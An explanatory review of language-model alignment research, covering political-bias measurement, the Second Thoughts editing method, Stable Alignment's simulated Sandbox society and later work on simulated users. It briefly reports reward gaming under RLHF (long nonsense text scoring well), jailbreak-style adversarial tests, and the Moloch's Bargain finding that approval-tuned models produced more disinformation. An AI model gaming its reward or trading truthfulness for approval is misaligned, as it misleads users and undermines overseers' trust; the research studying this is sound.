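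The same model can appear to lean differently when measured against other reference data. In *How GPT-2 Gets More Politically Biased Over Time*, a classifier labeled 47.9% of GPT-2's articles as center and 46.8% as right-leaning, leaving about 5% left-leaning. According to *Measuring Political Bias in GPT-2*, an account of the same research, the classifier's labels came from AllSides, whose outlet ratings draw on experts from both parties and members of the public. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, illustrated their paper with samples that mostly leaned left. The prompts also differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but neither classifier is enough to establish which way GPT-2 actually leaned.

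Even with perfect labels, equal distance from both sides would be a poor target for factual questions, because when one side is right about a fact, a text halfway between the two is partly wrong. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, proposes that AI systems aim for accuracy on facts and neutrality on lawful differences in values. That seems a better goal, although people disagree about which questions are factual. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* calls true neutrality "theoretically and practically impossible", but argues that developers can approximate it.

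The reward also may not distinguish balanced text from text that avoids politics. Text gets the highest reward when the classifier cannot assign it to either side, which might be true of a fair summary of both parties' views on abortion or of a paragraph about gardening. Liu and colleagues designed the direct bias measure to test whether a model can write for both sides, but it also falls to zero if the model's text is equally bland for both.

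### Later measurements of political bias

By 2025 most people encountered language models as chatbots, and researchers often gave them political questionnaires. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), the study of 14 models that Vosoughi discussed with reporters, had argued for using these two axes instead of a single line from left to right. Two axes are an improvement on Liu and colleagues' classifier, which has no place for libertarian views. But Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out that the test is not a scientifically valid survey, and that differences in prompting have led researchers to different findings.

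Questionnaires also bear little resemblance to ordinary use. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer instead measured how slanted users found the models' answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Their method needs no reference collection of news articles, but it relies on the public's judgment, and some people may find an accurate answer slanted.

Anthropic tests for political bias by giving a chatbot matching requests from opposite political sides and checking whether both get the same quality of help. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wants Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", at a time when the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, a related idea is the "Ideological Turing Test", in which the model should describe a political view so well that people who hold it would agree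 with the description.

In Anthropic's November 2025 results, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The grader was Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. As a check, the company had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, which is another case of the problem of silence.

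Correction methods have also changed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) still uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards a model for responding to comparable topics from opposing sides in the same tone and with the same amount of help, so giving everyone a bland answer would no longer be enough. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) is closer to the 2021 method because it also changes a model's internal state as it writes. It finds a direction in the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) that corresponds to political bias, and steers against it in several languages. The direction comes from contrasting pairs based on Political Compass statements, so that test's weaknesses may carry over into the correction.

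### Second Thoughts: learning to edit a bad answer

Liu, Vosoughi and four others addressed a wider range of bad text in *Second Thoughts are Best* (2023), which they had presented at NeurIPS in 2022. A common way to teach a model good answers is to fine-tune it on examples of them, but this gives it little practice at recovering when a conversation already contains something bad, whether a user or the model wrote it. Their method, Second Thoughts, includes the bad answer in the training example and teaches the model to repair it.

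Suppose a parent asks a child to brush their teeth before bed. The bad answer is "No, I am wearing my new pajamas", and the good one is "No, I have already brushed my teeth." An algorithm finds a cheap way to turn the first into the second by inserting, deleting and replacing single tokens:

1. Replace "am" with "have".
2. Insert "already".
3. Replace "wearing" with "brushed".
4. Delete "new".
5. Replace "pajamas" with "teeth".

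If every edit costs 1, this chain costs 5, and so does a cruder chain that replaces the last five words one by one instead of keeping the shared word "my". If a replacement costs 1.5 instead, the first chain costs 6.5 and the second 7.5. By running the algorithm with different costs, the researchers get several chains, and therefore more training examples, from one pair of answers.

They then fine-tune a language model on the whole sequence: the request, the bad answer, the edits and the good answer. Given a new request and a bad answer, the trained model writes out its edits and then the corrected version. A person can read the edits and fix any that are wrong. The algorithm chose the training edits to keep the total change small, so they show what changed but don't explain why pajamas are a poor excuse.

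A model trained this way can still produce a decent answer that doesn't fit the request. The researchers therefore refine it with reinforcement learning, in one of two ways. In adversarial imitation learning, they train a second model on mismatched examples, in which the good answer belongs to a different situation, and penalize the main model for writing like the second one. In value modeling, they train a classifier to tell good demonstrations from bad ones and use its output as the reward.

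### Three collections of moral judgments

The pairs of answers came from three existing datasets. Moral Stories describes everyday situations, each with a moral and an immoral action. MIC, the Moral Integrity Corpus, has about 38,000 chatbot replies to questions, and annotators judged the replies against rules of thumb about right and wrong. ETHICS covers several branches of moral philosophy. The researchers used its section on duties, which has about 25,000 examples. Many of them pair a request with a reasonable or an unreasonable excuse, like the one about the pajamas.

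*Second Thoughts are Best* reports better results than the competing methods on all three datasets, and human raters confirmed the improvement. The model also adapted well to other collections of values after seeing only a few examples from them. These tests cover only the repair of bad answers. The model doesn't learn when to leave a good answer alone, because each training pair starts from a bad one.

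The raters' political party affected their ratings, so even a human score for alignment depends partly on who is scoring. The researchers also note that the request, both answers and all the edits must fit within the length of text the model can process, which rules out long answers. They add that because human values change over time, a developer would have to retrain the model on newer data.

The political method also needs new data. It defines the center as the midpoint between ten news outlets as they were around 2020, while the standard of decency in Second Thoughts comes from the people who wrote and labeled three datasets. Both standards were fixed before training began. If the labels are wrong or out of date, more training only makes the model follow them more closely.

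## Training a model on a simulated society

Stable Alignment, the group's next method, takes its examples from conversations among language models, whereas Second Thoughts depended on answers that people had already labeled good or bad. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) posted the paper online as *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, and ICLR, a machine learning conference, published it as *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024). Vosoughi is the last author of both versions.

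### The complaint about RLHF

Liu and colleagues object that RLHF rewards whatever scores well. Their example is a model that avoids answering a controversial question by writing long, nonsensical text, which gets a high score. As in the paper on Second Thoughts, they also object to fine-tuning on good examples alone, but here their reason is that a model that has seen few bad answers is easier to "jailbreak", or trick into writing what its developers tried to prevent.

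More broadly, they complain that language models learn in isolation. People learn norms by saying something, seeing how others react and adjusting. A model that never gets such reactions tends to answer problematic questions with a stock refusal, showing no sign that it understands what is wrong with them.

### A hundred agents on a grid

Sandbox, the simulated society, is a 10 by 10 grid with one language-model agent in each cell. The researchers ran three societies, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. They took 9,662 questions on controversial or risky subjects from a collection that Anthropic released. A typical question is how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

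Each question goes through a feedback procedure called Back-Scatter:

1. One agent drafts an answer. If the agent has answered a similar question before, the program adds the old answer to the prompt, which keeps the agent's opinions consistent.
2. The program shows the draft to some of the other agents, chosen partly at random. Each of them rates it from 1 to 7 and gives a reason.
3. The first agent revises the draft in light of the feedback, and the program stores the revision in that agent's memory.
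4. ChatGPT, acting as an observer without a memory, rates the draft and the revision.

One rating measures alignment with social values, and the other measures engagement, meaning how much the rater would like to continue the conversation. A simulation stops when the product of the two average ratings no longer rises. Because the averages are multiplied, a society of harmless but dull agents would not score well.

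Liu and colleagues also compared societies built on different models. A GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not perform significantly better than one with 6.8 billion. Models that had already been through alignment training reached better ratings in fewer interactions.

### Three stages of training

The simulations produced 169,000 training examples. The project's code page, *Stable Alignment*, gives the number for each stage:

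| Stage | What the model receives | What it learns to write | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A question | The best-rated answer, and not the worse ones | 48,800 |
| Self-critic | A question and an answer | Feedback on the answer | 94,600 |
| Realignment | A question with a bad answer attached | Feedback, then a better answer | 25,600 |

Realignment resembles Second Thoughts, but instead of a list of edits, the model writes a criticism in ordinary language, which can explain what was wrong.

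The self-critic stage is ordinary fine-tuning. Imitation and realignment use a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which compares several answers to the same question:

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\ 0\}$$

Here $J_i$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on answer $i$, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability, and $r_i$ is the answer's rating. The first term makes the best answer more probable. The second penalizes each worse answer that is still too probable, meaning that its loss does not yet exceed the best answer's loss by the gap between their ratings times the constant $M$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties, and the researchers recommend 0.2.

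Suppose $M$ is 0.1 and the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.0. Two other answers, both rated 2, have losses of 1.2 and 2.0. Their ratings are 5 below the best, so the margin for both is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The penalty for the first is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. For the second, 1.0 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −0.5, which the formula replaces with zero. The total is 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.06. The paper's pseudocode averages 0.3 and −0.5 before applying the cutoff, which gives −0.1 and so no penalty.

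A large $M$ could defeat the paper's stated purpose for the margin, which is to make training push harder against lower-rated answers. The training command on the code page sets $M$ to 10. If that value multiplies ratings on the 1-to-7 scale, an answer rated one point below the best would avoid the penalty only if its loss were 10 higher, and hardly any fluent text is that improbable. The penalty would then almost always apply. While it applies, the margin only adds a constant to the loss, so training would push equally hard against an answer rated 6 and one rated 2.

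### Results for a small model

The researchers started from Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training took about 10 hours on eight graphics processors. Human raters then scored the model's answers from 1 to 10 on 200 questions from the Anthropic collection, none of which had appeared in Sandbox. An adversarial version of the test attached a bad answer to each question.

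| Model | Standard test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on good Sandbox answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| RLHF (an open-source version) | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| Stable Alignment | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT | 7.72 | 8.43 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. RRHF trains a model to rank answers in the order of their ratings. Stable Alignment beat both and came close to ChatGPT with a model small enough for a university lab to train.

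It also did better than the other methods on Moral Stories, MIC and ETHICS, though on ETHICS it led RRHF by only 65% to 63%. The lead was much larger on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, at 53% to 38%. Stronger models gained less, with Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn going from 7.33 to 7.55 on the standard test.

In a separate study, 206 people in the United States rated answers from four models from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Stable Alignment scored 5.52 for harmlessness, close to ChatGPT's 5.69 and well above the 4.25 of the fine-tuned Alpaca. It scored higher than ChatGPT for engagement, 4.68 to 4.15, and about the same for helpfulness, honesty and impartiality. ChatGPT often opened with "As an AI language model", which probably lowered its engagement score.

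### Where the gains come from

Liu and colleagues tested the model after each stage. After imitation alone, it scored 6.43 on the standard test and 6.27 on the adversarial one, about the same as DPO and RRHF. The self-critic stage raised these scores to 6.56 and 6.59, so nearly all of the model's lead over the other methods came from the final stage, realignment.

Realignment trains the model on questions with bad answers attached, and the adversarial test uses the same format with new questions. The model's score of 8.23 is therefore little evidence of how it would handle the many other forms of jailbreak, such as a request to play a criminal in a story. Still, realignment must have taught the model more than how to handle this format, because it also improved scores on the standard test and on TruthfulQA, where no bad answer appears in the question. Also training models with DPO and RRHF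 on realignment examples would show how much the rest of the method contributes.

The benefit of having a society depends on the measure. The researchers trained another copy of the model on data from a simulation with a single agent. It scored 7.22 on the standard test, against 7.35 with the full society and 5.49 for plain Alpaca, so one agent was enough for 93% of the improvement. On a set of prompts that tend to draw toxic text, where higher scores are better, plain Alpaca got 10.6, the single-agent version 11.5 and the full version 13.7. There one agent gave only 29% of the improvement. (The paper credits these scores to "PerplexityAPI", probably a slip for Perspective API, which rates toxicity, so it is hard to know how much a point means.)

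Even the toxicity result does not show that many agents are necessary. According to the paper, a lone agent has no chance to improve during the simulation, so the comparison changes both the number of agents and the amount of revision. A single agent that criticized and revised its own drafts might do as well as a hundred. The hundred agents also differ little from one another, since all the agents in a society run on the same model and the prompt for a draft identifies each one only by a number and its earlier answers.

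### Whose values?

The prompt for rating a draft in Sandbox defines a good answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, although the paper describes Sandbox as encouraging social norms to emerge from discussion. The agents can work out what these criteria mean for a particular question, but they can't change them. The human raters received the same criteria, so the evaluation shows that the model learned the intended values, but it would look just as successful if the criteria had left out something important.

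The agents also had values from their earlier training. OpenAI had used human feedback to train both GPT-4, whose agents supplied 38% of the examples, and ChatGPT, which acted as the observer. Stable Alignment trains without a reward model but gets much of its data from models that other people's reward models had shaped. It does avoid one danger of RLHF, because its ratings are fixed before training starts. The language model can't learn to exploit the rater's weaknesses by trying new answers, but any mistakes already in the ratings remain.

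Liu and colleagues have a partial reply. They repeated the simulation using only agents that had not been trained on a reward model, such as text-davinci-002. The resulting model scored 7.31 instead of 7.35 on the standard test, and its score on the adversarial test was practically unchanged. So the agents do not need RLHF. The reply would be complete if the observer had no RLHF training either, but if ChatGPT still provided the ratings, the simulation still relied on an RLHF-trained model to judge the answers.

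The authors also acknowledge that Sandbox treats norms as static, that the experiments are in English, and that simulations with publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream values. They suggest giving agents access to search engines to keep up with changing norms, using multilingual models, and representing smaller communities with models trained on those communities' text.

Telling an existing model to play a member of the community would take fewer resources, but recent evidence is discouraging. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave agents cultural profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and had them discuss subjects such as labor and education. In nearly half of the cases, the agents failed from the start to show their assigned values. A society of such agents could have diverse profiles but mostly express the values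 of the underlying model.

### Simulated interaction as training data since 2023

The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) treats simulated social interaction as a distinct source of training data and uses Stable Alignment as an example. Sandbox produces single questions and answers, but other researchers soon used longer exchanges. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated conversations in which characters pursue social goals, using only the conversations that another language model rated highly. The model became as good at reaching such goals as an agent based on GPT-4.

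*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses no already aligned agents. A single unaligned model answers a request and then plays everyone the answer might affect. It summarizes the consequences, criticizes its first answer and writes a better one, and the researchers fine-tune it on the results. In 875 human ratings, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way beat GPT-4 on alignment with human values. Pang and colleagues argue that models already know much about social norms from their original training and that the simulation gets them to use it. Their result makes it seem more likely that Stable Alignment did not need a hundred separate agents.

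Letting one model write every part can make simulated conversations unrealistic. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared conversations written by one all-knowing model with conversations between two agents that could not see each other's goals. In a bargaining task, the all-knowing model's characters reached a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the separate agents. In a task where two strangers look for a mutual friend, the all-knowing model's characters named the right person suspiciously early.

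Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the all-knowing model's conversations and had it bargain as a separate agent. Its rate of deals rose to 93%, but it had apparently learned to agree rather than negotiate. It barely improved in the mutual-friend task, where the all-knowing model had relied on knowing the answer in advance.

The critique applies only partly to Sandbox, whose agents answer separately and have no secret goals to leak. It applies more to the single-model method, although Pang and colleagues included a moderator that limits what each character learns. The warning about style applies to both, because a model trained on simulated conversations will copy how the characters talk, including their unrealistic readiness to agree.

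Approval from simulated people can also teach a model bad behavior. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people compared the messages in pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the winners. This fine-tuning is close to the imitation stage of Stable Alignment. One of the two training methods also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

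Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Human judges also preferred the trained model's sales pitches 56% of the time.

The simulated audience in El and Zou's experiment chose what it liked, while the raters in Sandbox also had to judge whether an answer was harmless and honest. That instruction probably matters more than the social setting. But Sandbox also rewards engagement, and giving engagement more weight would make it more like that experiment.

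In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether what an assistant learns from simulated people carries over to real ones. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. When the simulated user was a language model told to play a person, the trained assistant won 51% of comparisons with the untrained one, which is no detectable gain. When the researchers first fine-tuned the simulated user on real people's messages to chatbots, the assistant won 58%.

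A larger role-playing model did not help. Suh and colleagues think such models are too predictable, so the assistant never learns to deal with users who skip steps, phrase things confusingly or get frustrated. This is less of a problem for Stable Alignment now, because its training data contain no extended conversations with users, and human raters preferred its answers. But the paper proposes longer dialogues as a next step, and the realism of the simulated users would matter in those.

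Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, found a similar gap for agents that carry out tasks. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real users, but in 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the users. The researchers built a simulator from human conversations and trained it to be difficult in realistic ways, such as withholding information or changing its requirements. Agents trained with this simulator did better on all nine other simulators than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Because these tests used simulated users, they are weaker evidence than the test with 283 people.

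In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on the simulated user's own satisfaction did better than those trained on an outside judge's scores, and needed much less computation. The ratings in Sandbox's training data came from an outside observer, so the agents' own ratings may be worth trying there.
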